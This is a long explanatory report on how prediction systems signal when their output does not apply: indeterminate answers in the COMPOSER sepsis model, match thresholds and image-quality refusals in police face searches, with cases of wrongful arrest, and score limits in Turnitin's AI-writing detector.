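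A false alert can lead to antibiotics and tests that the patient doesn't need. It can also fix a doctor's attention on sepsis when the real problem is a blood clot in the lungs. False alerts can also harm other patients, because staff who see many of them may ignore a true one, as a co-author of the San Diego deployment study told Fortune (2024) in *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis*.

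A missed case delays treatment, and staff who are used to getting alerts may be reassured when none appears. Missing data add to the danger, because a low score may only reflect a lack of measurements.

### How COMPOSER works

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe the model in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. Every hour, the model takes in 34 vital signs and laboratory results and six other facts, such as age and length of stay. If a measurement has no new value, the software uses the last one, or the average if there is no earlier value.

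The first step reduces the influence of old values. The software multiplies each value, expressed as a distance from the training average, by the weight

w = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²δ/24))),

where δ is the number of hours since the measurement and α is a number that the model learns for each variable. A fresh value has a weight of 1. If α is 1, a day-old value has a weight of 0.54 and a two-day-old value 0.24, so old results drift towards the average. Doctors order more tests for patients who look ill, and a model could learn to predict sepsis from the ordering itself. This would work badly at a hospital with different habits, and the weighting lets COMPOSER allow for a result's age without relying directly on how often staff order tests.

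A small neural network called an encoder then turns the weighted values into 40 numbers. COMPOSER compares these with two reference sets of encoded hours from the training data, one from patients who were developing sepsis and one from patients who were not. The developers left out hours with too much missing data or on which the model was badly wrong. They tried various limits and kept those that performed best on a measure that penalises missed sepsis more than false alerts.

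The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. The lower an hour's total similarity to the members of a set, the stranger it is. COMPOSER then computes a conformal p-value, the share of the set that is at least as strange as the new hour. If the p-value is above 0.05 for either set, the hour passes. For example, if 3% of the septic set and 12% of the non-septic set are at least as strange as a patient's latest hour, the hour passes because 12% is above the 5% threshold. If both were 3%, the answer would be "indeterminate".

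Zadorozhny and colleagues found that density estimates can treat patients with a rare outcome as unfamiliar. Using two sets avoids this problem because a septic patient only has to resemble other septic patients to count as familiar.

When an hour's data passes the check, a second small network computes a risk score between 0 and 1, and a score above the threshold triggers an alert. The check is meant to catch bad inputs and unfamiliar patients. It does little to catch ambiguous patients, since a patient who resembles both sets passes easily.

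COMPOSER withheld its score for about a quarter of non-septic hours in intensive care, even at the hospital where it was trained. Its cut-off of 0.05 guarantees a rate of only 5% among familiar patients if the reference cases are typical of new ones, but the developers had selected theirs for completeness and low error.

### Results on past patients

Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on patients from San Diego and from Emory University Hospital. The six patient groups, three from intensive care and three from emergency departments, included 515,720 patients and more than 6 million hourly predictions. COMPOSER labeled about 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic hours indeterminate. In a typical group, it labeled every septic hour indeterminate for 1.1% of septic patients, so it could not give an early alert for them.

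The outside test at Emory compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network that used the same number of inputs. In intensive care, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alerts per patient-hour and the plain network produced 0.296. In a 20-bed unit, that would be about 21 false alerts a day instead of 142.

The positive predictive value barely changed, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the plain network. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. About 3% of the hours were septic, the plain network wrongly flagged 33% of non-septic hours, and its threshold was meant to catch 80% of septic ones. The standard formula then gives

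positive predictive value = (0.80 × 0.03) / (0.80 × 0.03 + 0.33 × 0.97) ≈ 7%.

Even if the network had caught every septic hour, the figure would be below 9%. The article doesn't explain the discrepancy. There is also a discrepancy in the opposite direction for COMPOSER in Emory's emergency department, where the formula gives about 27% but the reported value is 13.4%. The researchers may have counted alerts differently for different measures. For example, they silenced the model for six hours after each alert, which removes repeated alerts from a count.

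The large fall in false alerts is therefore less certain than it looks. If false alerts fell by 85% and the positive predictive value stayed the same, correct alerts must also have fallen by about 85%. That would be a poor trade-off unless most of the lost correct alerts were repeats about the same patients.

Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the reduction in false alerts to the indeterminate label, but the plain network they used for comparison also lacked the weighting of old values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect. COMPOSER wrongly flagged 9.3% of non-septic hours, 23.7 percentage points fewer than the plain network, and labelled about 26% of such hours indeterminate. If nearly all the indeterminate hours would otherwise have caused false alerts, the label could account for the whole difference. If COMPOSER labelled hours indeterminate regardless of whether they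 would have caused false alerts, the label would have removed only about a quarter of the plain network's false alerts. Running COMPOSER on the same patients without the label would show how much it contributed, but the main article reports no such test.

Some false alerts were still useful. About half were for patients who, within 72 hours, had another serious problem, such as an infection without organ failure, or developed sepsis too late for the alert to count as correct.

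### Results in two emergency departments

The best evidence that COMPOSER helps patients is *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024), which compared 5,065 septic patients from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. When a nurse opened a high-scoring patient's chart, an alert listed the main reasons for the score. The nurse could reply that there was no suspected infection, that treatment or tests were under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately.

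The system produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses chose to notify a doctor in more than half of cases and left only 5.9% of alerts unanswered. Patients whose nurses notified a doctor got antibiotics sooner, although nurses may have notified doctors more often about patients who were obviously ill.

After the launch, 9.49% of septic patients died in hospital. A statistical model based on earlier trends, the season and the mix of patients predicted 11.39% without COMPOSER, with a 95% interval of 9.79% to 13.00%. The difference amounts to 22 additional survivors. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that mortality would rise. A rise is plausible, because the five months after the launch included the winter, when sepsis outcomes are worse.

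The number of alerts is another reason for caution. At 235 a month, there were about 1,100 alerts in total. If 20% to 25% were correct, as in tests of the model on past patients, at most 280 septic patients had a correct alert. At the predicted death rate, about 32 of them would have died, so the alerts would have had to prevent most of those deaths to save 22 people. Either the alerts were much more accurate in live use than in those tests, or something else contributed.

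The hospital had spent six months preparing, with educational sessions and regular feedback for nurses. Boussina and colleagues suggest that this project may have made staff more alert to sepsis in general. Every emergency department in the system used COMPOSER, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Mortality fell significantly at the hospital that serves many poorer patients but not at the specialist centre, though both used the same model.

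The study cannot show whether the indeterminate answer contributed to the benefit, because the hospital introduced the check, the risk score, the alert and the training together. The check may have helped by sparing nurses false alerts, so that they trusted the others. To find out, a hospital would have to run the alert with and without the check, preferably assigning patients at random. The study also didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics, though fewer false alerts should help these patients most.

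### COMPOSER-LLM

The San Diego team later tried to reduce false alerts by having a language model read the clinical notes. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting system, COMPOSER-LLM, in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert immediately. For scores from 0.5 to 0.75, Mixtral 8x7B, an open model far weaker than today's best, searches the notes for signs such as fever or a positive blood culture. A separate program uses these signs to rank severe sepsis and 18 conditions that resemble it as possible diagnoses. For each condition, it multiplies how common the condition is by the probability of each sign given that condition. This treats the signs as independent, although some, such as low blood pressure and organ failure, often occur together. The system alerts if severe sepsis ranks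 in the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

The researchers call these middle scores "high-uncertainty", but they are different from the indeterminate cases. A patient with a score of 0.6 has passed the familiarity check, and the case is merely ambiguous. COMPOSER-LLM therefore addresses a different problem, and it sensibly uses information that the first model did not have.

In a six-week test on 754 emergency visits, with the alerts hidden from staff, the positive predictive value rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, and the share of septic patients detected stayed at 70.8%. The scoring rules probably favoured the system. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five diagnoses, but an alert for another patient counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. In use, the system alerts whenever severe sepsis is in the top five, so the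 count may omit some alerts that nurses would regard as false.

Two physicians on the research team also reviewed 50 false positives, and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert occurred. The team's blog post, *COMPOSER-LLM*, argues that this raises the "effective" positive predictive value above 80%. These alerts may well have been useful, but the suspected infections are weak evidence that the system recognises sepsis, because for middle scores it requires signs of a suspected bacterial infection before it alerts.

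The hospital switched to COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that the share of alerts answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The time to antibiotics did not change significantly. But the abstract lists 2,539 alerts over about 20 months with the old system and 1,978 over eight months with the new one. If it counted alerts the same way throughout, staff dismissed about 35 a month before the switch and 50 a month after it, so their burden may have grown.

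This was another before-and-after comparison by the same hospital. No randomised trial or outside evaluation of COMPOSER seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Randomised trials of sepsis software are feasible. Boussina and colleagues cite one of 142 intensive care patients that found lower mortality.

### What to do with an indeterminate patient

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. In the emergency departments, neither triggers an alert, so the two look the same to a nurse. The label therefore does not prevent false reassurance when data are missing, which was one of the main benefits the researchers had claimed for it.

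There are reasons not to send a message when the answer is indeterminate. In intensive care at Emory, about 13% of septic hours and 26% of non-septic hours were indeterminate, so only about 1.5% of indeterminate hours were septic, compared with 0.9% of hours with a low score. An indeterminate patient is therefore slightly more likely to be developing sepsis than a low-scoring one, but much less likely than a patient with an alert. In a 20-bed unit, about five patients would also be indeterminate at any time, and hourly messages about each would total about 120 a day, several times the number of false alerts the system produces.

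However, the averages hide differences between patients. Shashikumar and colleagues propose grouping indeterminate cases by risk score and how much data is missing, and recommending an action for each group. Their example is ordering more laboratory tests. The other actions in this table are invented to show how a hospital might complete the scheme.

| | Few values missing | Many values missing |
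|---|---|---|
| **High score** | A doctor examines the patient | The nurse orders the missing tests and tells a doctor |
| **Low score** | Usual care, with a note that the score may not apply | The nurse repeats the vital signs, and the software tries again |

A score that failed the check is a poor basis for a diagnosis, but it may be good enough to decide whom to examine first. The software could also message staff only after a patient's answer has been indeterminate for several hours in a row, which would spare them many messages about new arrivals whose test results are pending. Nobody has tested whether such a scheme finds sepsis sooner.

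### The indeterminate rate as a warning about the model

A hospital can count the indeterminate answers even if no nurse sees them. The developers' blog post, *Making AI Algorithms Safer*, suggests tracking the weekly or monthly indeterminate rate and reviewing the model when the rate passes a set limit. If the rate in an emergency department normally stays near 15% and then reaches 25%, the laboratory may have changed its equipment, or a new group of patients may have started to arrive. The main advantage is speed, because a hospital can count indeterminate answers immediately but has to establish which patients had sepsis before it can measure accuracy.

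The 2021 results suggest that the indeterminate rate can stay steady even when accuracy declines. COMPOSER wrongly flagged 7.0% of non-septic hours in intensive care in San Diego and 9.3% at Emory. Its positive predictive value fell from 38.0% to 24.3%, partly because sepsis was rarer at Emory. Yet the indeterminate rate for non-septic hours varied only from 24.6% to 27.8% across all three intensive-care groups, so a hospital watching for a large jump would not have noticed the decline. The heart-valve study by Azizmalayeri and colleagues found the same weakness at one hospital, where the model was less accurate even for patients who looked familiar.

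The indeterminate rate can also rise without a loss of accuracy among the patients who still get scores, for instance when the laboratory is slow for a week. It is most useful as a prompt to investigate, alongside direct measures of accuracy. In the live system, Boussina and colleagues tracked the typical value of each input and measured sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks, with limits that would trigger retraining. They don't mention tracking the indeterminate rate.

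### Epic's sepsis model

Far more hospitals use the sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of health-record software. Epic released the first version in 2018. The San Diego team's 2025 paper cites an early outside evaluation in which the model detected 33% of septic patients and 12% of its alerts were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside estimates of the model's AUROC ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%.

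One fault of Epic's model was that it used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could "predict" sepsis after a doctor had begun treating it. This may explain why, in the 2021 COMPOSER paper, 35.9% of Epic's alerts in San Diego's emergency department were correct, compared with 20.8% of COMPOSER's. But Epic's alerts typically came only about six minutes before doctors suspected an infection, while COMPOSER's came an hour before. An alert is more likely to be correct when the diagnosis is almost obvious, but it is also less useful.

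Epic's second version, released in 2022, no longer has this fault and adjusts to each hospital's own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC was 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version. When thresholds were set to detect 60% of septic patients, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. The threshold needed for this ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. Staff would still have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations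 were still using the old one.

Epic advises against using the new version's score during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because early scores vary too much without one. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and left out patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At the University of Michigan, which had the highest share, detecting 60% of the remaining septic patients means detecting only about 42% of all septic patients.

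COMPOSER rejected every septic hour for 1.1% of septic patients, which looks much better, but this figure has a similar gap. The model makes its first prediction two hours after a patient arrives in the emergency department, and Shashikumar and colleagues excluded anyone who was already septic by then. When patients arrive with sepsis, staff have to recognise it without a usable score from either model.

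## Letting a face search return no match

A police face search compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of known faces and lists the most similar ones. If the culprit is not in the database, the right answer is "no match", but software that always lists its nearest faces will list innocent people instead. A search system can give two applicability signals. It can refuse a picture that is too poor to search with, and it can report "no match" when no face is similar enough. Both signals make the police miss some genuine leads, which is why British police chiefs reportedly dropped a stricter threshold in 2024, a month after ordering it.

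### How a search works

The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for a Florida man whom police arrested after a face search, describes the usual steps. An operator uploads a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image, which is often a frame from a security camera. The software finds the face and turns it into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. It then computes a similarity score between this template and each one in the database, and lists the highest-scoring people as candidates. A list can contain dozens or even hundreds of faces.

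British police search a database of about 19 million custody photographs roughly 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the national search software. Florida's system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving-licence photographs, so it covers many people with no criminal record.

In an invented example, police run a face search for a burglar seen on a doorbell camera. The table gives the three highest scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

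| Rank | Burglar in the database | Burglar not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 (the burglar) | 0.74 (innocent) |
| 2 | 0.74 (innocent) | 0.70 (innocent) |
| 3 | 0.70 (innocent) | 0.69 (innocent) |

Software that always lists three faces gives officers three names in both searches. With a similarity threshold of 0.80, it lists only faces that score at least that high, so officers get only the burglar's name in the first search and "no match" in the second. Similarity scores can all be low at once, unlike the mole sorter's percentages.

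The threshold can still fail. A blurred picture might lower the burglar's score to 0.72, and a database ten times as large might include an innocent man who scores 0.83. The probability that two pictures show the same person also depends on how likely the culprit is to be in the database and how many lookalikes it contains, so a score of 0.91 does not mean a 91% probability.

### Why a witness picks the lookalike

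Police often test a candidate from a face search by putting his photograph in a line-up with several "fillers", people known to be innocent and chosen because they look like him. But the software picked the candidate out of millions of people because he looks like the culprit, so he will usually resemble the culprit more than the fillers do. A witness with a good memory of the culprit is then likely to choose him, even if he is innocent.

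When a witness picks out a man whom police found through a face search, the choice mostly repeats what the software has already found, that he looks like the culprit. If police had found him through a fingerprint, the choice would be new evidence, because an innocent man would resemble the culprit only by chance. The choice still has some value after a face search, because a witness who noticed something the camera missed, such as a scar, could reject the candidate.

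The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after face searches, and in more than half of them a witness chose the wrong person from a line-up. Detroit and Indiana now prohibit arrests based only on a search result followed by a line-up. We can't calculate an error rate from the 15 cases without knowing how many arrests followed face searches. The count is also a minimum, since an innocent person who pleaded guilty might never appear in it.

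### Open-set search

Researchers call a search open-set if the person may be missing from the database. Two rates describe how well the software does. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* defines them for cameras that scan passers-by, and for a search of stored photographs they become

true positive identification rate = searches that return the right person / searches for people in the database

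false positive identification rate = searches that return anybody / searches for people not in the database.

Without a threshold, the false positive identification rate is 100%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Some police rules rely on tests of face recognition algorithms by NIST, the US standards agency. For example, a model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet allows only algorithms that NIST has evaluated. It also requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but lets each agency set the percentage. An algorithm that does well in NIST's tests can still perform badly in a police department that searches with poor pictures or sets no match threshold.

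The size of the database matters too, for the base-rate reason given earlier. Computer Weekly reports a 2023 British test of software from the Japanese company NEC. At a threshold of 0.6, it falsely matched one person in 6,000 against a list of 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 against a list of 1,000. Both figures work out at one false match per 60 million comparisons. If that rate also held for 19 million photographs, the share of searches for absent people that returned at least one innocent person would be

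1 − e^(−19/60) ≈ 27%.

For Florida's 38.5 million images, it would be 47%. Other software and pictures would give different figures, but a threshold that suits a short list can be far too low for a national database.

Live cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, and nearly everyone who walks past should produce no alert, so "no match" can be a normal answer. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's cameras in London were correct, and the police made 962 arrests. Searches of stored photographs are harder because the databases are much larger and the probe images are often worse.

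The people who use the software also have to follow the threshold. In 2015, detectives in Jacksonville, Florida, searched FACES using a poor photograph of a man who had sold $50 worth of crack cocaine. The ACLU says the software gave the result a low confidence score, but an analyst still sent officers the name of Willie Allen Lynch as the likely seller. Lynch maintained that the match was false and couldn't get the records he needed to challenge it. If the software had returned "no match" for low scores, the analyst would have had no name to send.

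### Refusing a poor picture

The other signal is poor image quality, which software can detect before the search. It can measure the number of pixels between the eyes, the angle of the head and the evenness of the lighting, and refuse a picture that falls short. Custody and licence photographs usually show a well-lit face looking straight at the camera. A shadowed face filmed from above differs from all of them for reasons unrelated to identity, so the similarity scores are less informative. A useful refusal would also suggest a remedy, such as exporting the original video or looking for footage from another camera.

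Many safeguards leave this judgment to the operator. The Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective Facial Recognition* policy permits a search only if the picture meets its image rules. According to the ACLU, training materials for FACES warn that poor pictures give unreliable results but set no numerical minimum for picture quality.

On 11 November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published a report on searches of stored photographs. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays The Guardian's coverage, reports that the inspectors found users had uploaded blurred images and images containing several faces, which made the system less able to return reliable matches. An automatic check could have refused the blurred images and, for images with several faces,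 asked the user to mark which one to search for.

Refusing poor frames loses leads, because such a frame may be the only picture the police have, and searching with one sometimes finds the right person. Limits on image size can also exclude photographs in the database, as happened in Scotland. Computer Weekly reports that a review there found "a sizeable portion" of custody photographs could not be searched. Police Scotland blamed a software fault that saved them below the recommended minimum size. The reviewers worried that crimes would go undetected. Innocent people are also at risk, because if the culprit's photograph can't be searched, a search without a threshold would list only lookalikes.

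A compromise would be to still run the search when the picture is poor, but mark every candidate as unreliable and bar officers from using those candidates in a line-up. This keeps some of the leads but works only if the mark stays attached when one officer sends the result to another.

### Britain's higher threshold

In December 2025, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (The Guardian and Liberty Investigates) reported that British police had adopted a stricter threshold and then abandoned it. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a government-commissioned review that the national search was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold to significantly reduce this bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained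 that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". According to council documents cited by Liberty Investigates, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with potential matches from 56% to 14%.

Official sources confirm the bias, but the account of the reversal relies on the documents that the journalists saw. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software (NPL, 2025). At a lower setting, the software's false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to news coverage collected by the AI Incident Database. In 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database, the software would therefore return a false match less than once if the people searched for were white and about 55 times if they were Black. The Home Office acknowledges that, at the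 setting police use, some groups are more likely to appear wrongly in the results "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists the current threshold.

At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% would cut the number of searches that return potential matches from 14,000 to 3,500. But a potential match can be an innocent lookalike, so the fall doesn't show how many useful leads the forces lost.

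The laboratory's figures support the forces' complaint. If the software also listed somebody in at most 5.5% of real searches for people who were not in the database, most of the 56% must have involved culprits who were in it, and the higher threshold would have lost at least 70% of those culprits. The Home Office reports that, at the setting in use, the software returned the right person in over 99% of test searches for people in the database.

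Scottish figures suggest the opposite. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive results from 4,006 searches, or 2%. The comparison is rough because some of these searches used a separate database of child abuse images and the review did not count every potential match. But if about 2% of English searches find the right person, most potential matches are lookalikes, and the higher threshold mainly removed names that would have wasted officers' time. The forces could test this by counting how many of the removed candidates later proved to be the culprit.

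Leads from face searches can be valuable. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* reports that the searches led to 19 arrests after disorder, identified one suspect within 10 minutes, and helped in the case of a burglar who admitted 79 break-ins. The Metropolitan Police says they spare officers from searching large numbers of images by hand, and that speed matters most in violent and sexual offences, where a suspect may strike again. POST reports 252,798 searches in 2024, though that figure measures use rather than benefit. The Home Office chose its examples because they went well, but the burglary case shows how much harm a lost lead can allow.

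The right threshold therefore depends on what officers do with a candidate. If they check each one properly, a false candidate wastes some of their time, and a low threshold makes sense. If they treat a candidate as a culprit, an innocent person may spend a night in jail. The Home Office assumes that officers will check properly. It points out that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both review any potential match and look for other evidence, and says that these safeguards reduce the risk from bias.

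The inspectors found that officers do not always follow these safeguards. Some investigators didn't know that results from retrospective facial recognition, the search of stored photographs, were "intelligence rather than evidence", according to the report as quoted by Bot Mutiny. Some made too few enquiries before acting on a potential match, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the police chiefs, replied that the police are committed to using it responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities". The findings don't show how common the lapses are, but they weaken the argument that human checks make a low threshold safe.

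Better software would ease the tradeoff. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec has reached version 5.9, and the company says its upgrades have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the planned replacement, made by Idemia, reports that some settings combine high accuracy with no significant difference between demographic groups. Police can still choose the settings, so they could lower the threshold again under the same pressure for more leads.

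### The arrest of Robert Dillon

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Nearly ten months later, a deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Prosecutors dropped the charges. Dillon sued on 10 June 2026, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026).

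No court seems to have ruled on his claims by early December 2026. The following account comes from his amended complaint, filed in July, so it is one side's version. His lawyers quote police notes and the arrest warrant for some points. They state others "upon information and belief", meaning they think them true but don't yet have direct proof.

The first failure concerned the picture. An officer attached two phone photographs to his report. Dillon's lawyers believe they showed a computer screen playing the security footage, and that police later used them for the search. The suspect's face was small, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. An automatic quality check could have stopped the case here by rejecting the photographs and prompting police to submit the original video, which the lawyers say the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, already had. The restaurant's manager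 had told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer, so older footage might have shown his face more clearly.

On 15 December, Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office emailed O'Connell the result of a face search. O'Connell's notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. A "no match" threshold would have ruled out this result only if it had been set above 93%, and nobody can tell whether that score was high without knowing the software's scale. The lawyers believe that Walters did not mention the poor picture, the other candidates' scores or the rule that a result is only a lead. If so, O'Connell received the result without any signal about whether it applied to his decision. If he had learned that nine other people scored 92%, for example, he would have had good reason to doubt the match.

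O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon recalls saying that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He recalls O'Connell replying that he was convinced Dillon was the suspect. On 10 January 2024, another officer showed the restaurant manager six photographs, and she wrote that she was "100% percent sure" of Dillon's. She had seen the suspect that night but had been too busy to follow what he said to the girl. Police never showed the girl the photographs.

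Two days later, a search of licence-plate cameras found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. That is weak evidence by itself, since he could have travelled in another car. The manager's remark was stronger evidence, because a man who lives 300 miles from a restaurant is unlikely to be a regular customer.

The lawyers believe O'Connell did no further work on the case for six months. On 31 July, he applied for a warrant. In the application, he repeated the "93% match" and presented the manager's choice as support for it. According to the complaint, he left out the quality of the picture, the licence-plate search, the phone call, the distance and the words "regular customer". A judge signed the warrant the next day without this information, which would have cast doubt on the match. A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August, and he spent the night in jail.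 Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

Jacksonville Beach police already had a written rule against relying on a search alone. Under the rule, results are "strictly investigative leads" and officers must act on the agency's "own identity determination". The ACLU objects that the rule doesn't define adequate evidence, so an officer could think that a line-up built around the search result was enough. This criticism seems fair, since a witness could pick a lookalike from that line-up and the rule would allow it as evidence.

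The agencies have publicly placed the responsibility on others. Jacksonville Beach police said that the decision on a warrant belongs to the state attorney's office. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs FACES, said that results are "never 'matches'" and that the officer was wrong to rely on one. Dillon's original lawsuit, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), also named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, but the July version does not. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if anyone offered a face search as grounds for arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. But his own office had allegedly reported a "93% match". According to the ACLU, it also wrongly arrested Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man who spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

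Angela Lipps also lived far from the crime, in Tennessee, when police in Fargo, North Dakota, had her arrested in July 2025. Her case became public in March 2026, and the ACLU lists it among the 15 known wrongful arrests. It argues that all of them followed the same pattern as Dillon's, in which police treated a search result as nearly conclusive, somebody then confirmed it by eye, and nobody looked for independent evidence. Distance is a recurring warning in these cases. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, describe Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother arrested on a warrant from Maryland, a state she had never visited. People do commit crimes far from home, so an address in another state doesn't clear anyone. But a search system could display the address beside the candidate's name and prompt officers to find evidence of travel before they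 seek a warrant.

### A ruling on arrests from a match alone

On 6 November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss a wrongful-arrest suit over a face recognition match. Alain Vizcay Osorio had sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, over a 2024 arrest for cheque fraud. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which cites Reuters. He also denied the detective qualified immunity, a legal protection for officials, at this stage.

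Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied only on the match, but the judge has not found this, and Osorio still has to prove it. Like Jacksonville Beach, Florence had a policy that treated search results only as leads, according to Osorio's complaint.

The ruling would be of limited help to Dillon because it does not bind courts in Florida, and the police there can point to a witness who chose his photograph. His case depends more on whether a line-up counts as corroboration when the face search supplied the suspect, and on what O'Connell left out of the warrant application.

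## Limiting scores and accusations about students

A university can mistake a score for proof, as police did with a face match. Software now estimates whether a student used AI to write an essay and whether a pupil is likely to drop out, and in 2020 a statistical model calculated exam grades for England. These judgments need different limits. A writing detector should give no score on a text it can't judge. A dropout score, even if accurate for every pupil, may not show which help to offer. There was a good technical reason to exempt very small classes from England's model, but the exemption gave their students an advantage.

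### What AI-writing detectors measure

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Many detectors measure this with perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the words of a text. Others learn the differences from large collections of human and AI writing.

Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI checks to universities, says its detector gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. The detector labels sentences above a threshold as AI and reports the percentage of sentences with that label. A result of 40% therefore means that 40% of the sentences crossed the threshold, not that there is a 40% probability that the student cheated.

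Short texts give the model little evidence. Turnitin warns that in a document of a few hundred words the result is mostly "all or nothing", so an essay that is partly the student's own can be scored as entirely AI-written. Longer texts that mix human and AI writing are also difficult to score, and a document that scores 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing.

More accurate detectors would not settle how schools should treat text that a student wrote and AI edited. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 abstracts of published papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–2015, before modern language models. The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of each abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%. For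 the edited abstracts from 2023–2025, Pangram flagged 80% and GPTZero flagged 49%.

The researchers present these edits as a stand-in for help that universities allow, which is generous because their prompt asked for rewriting and did not limit the model to correcting grammar. But the result shows that a detector responds to AI wording, regardless of who had the ideas. If a course permits AI editing, a correct detection doesn't establish that the student broke a rule, so the accusation depends on something the tool isn't designed to determine.

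Students who hide their use of AI are less likely to be flagged. When Karr and colleagues ran the AI rewrites through Undetectable AI, a program that disguises AI text, the two detectors flagged at most about 4% of them.

### When Turnitin withholds its score

Turnitin's software has several built-in limits, which its FAQ and Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* describe.

| Submission | What the instructor sees |
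|---|---|
| Under 300 words of continuous prose, or over 30,000 words | No score, and a notice that the file did not meet the requirements |
| A language other than English, Spanish, Japanese, Arabic, German, Dutch or Turkish | No score, and a notice that the tool works only for supported languages |
| 1% to 19% of sentences labelled AI | An asterisk, with no percentage and no highlighted sentences |
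| 20% or more of sentences labelled AI | The percentage, with the sentences highlighted |

The software also leaves lists, headings, tables and code out of the calculation. Turnitin tightened some of these limits after experience with real essays. In May 2023, it raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300 and began marking scores under 20% with an asterisk, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Since July 2024, new reports have shown no number for scores under 20%.

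The limits on length and language are good applicability signals because they work automatically, replace the score instead of appearing beside it, and give a reason. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* describes a test in which a competitor, OriginalityAI, also often refused very short texts.

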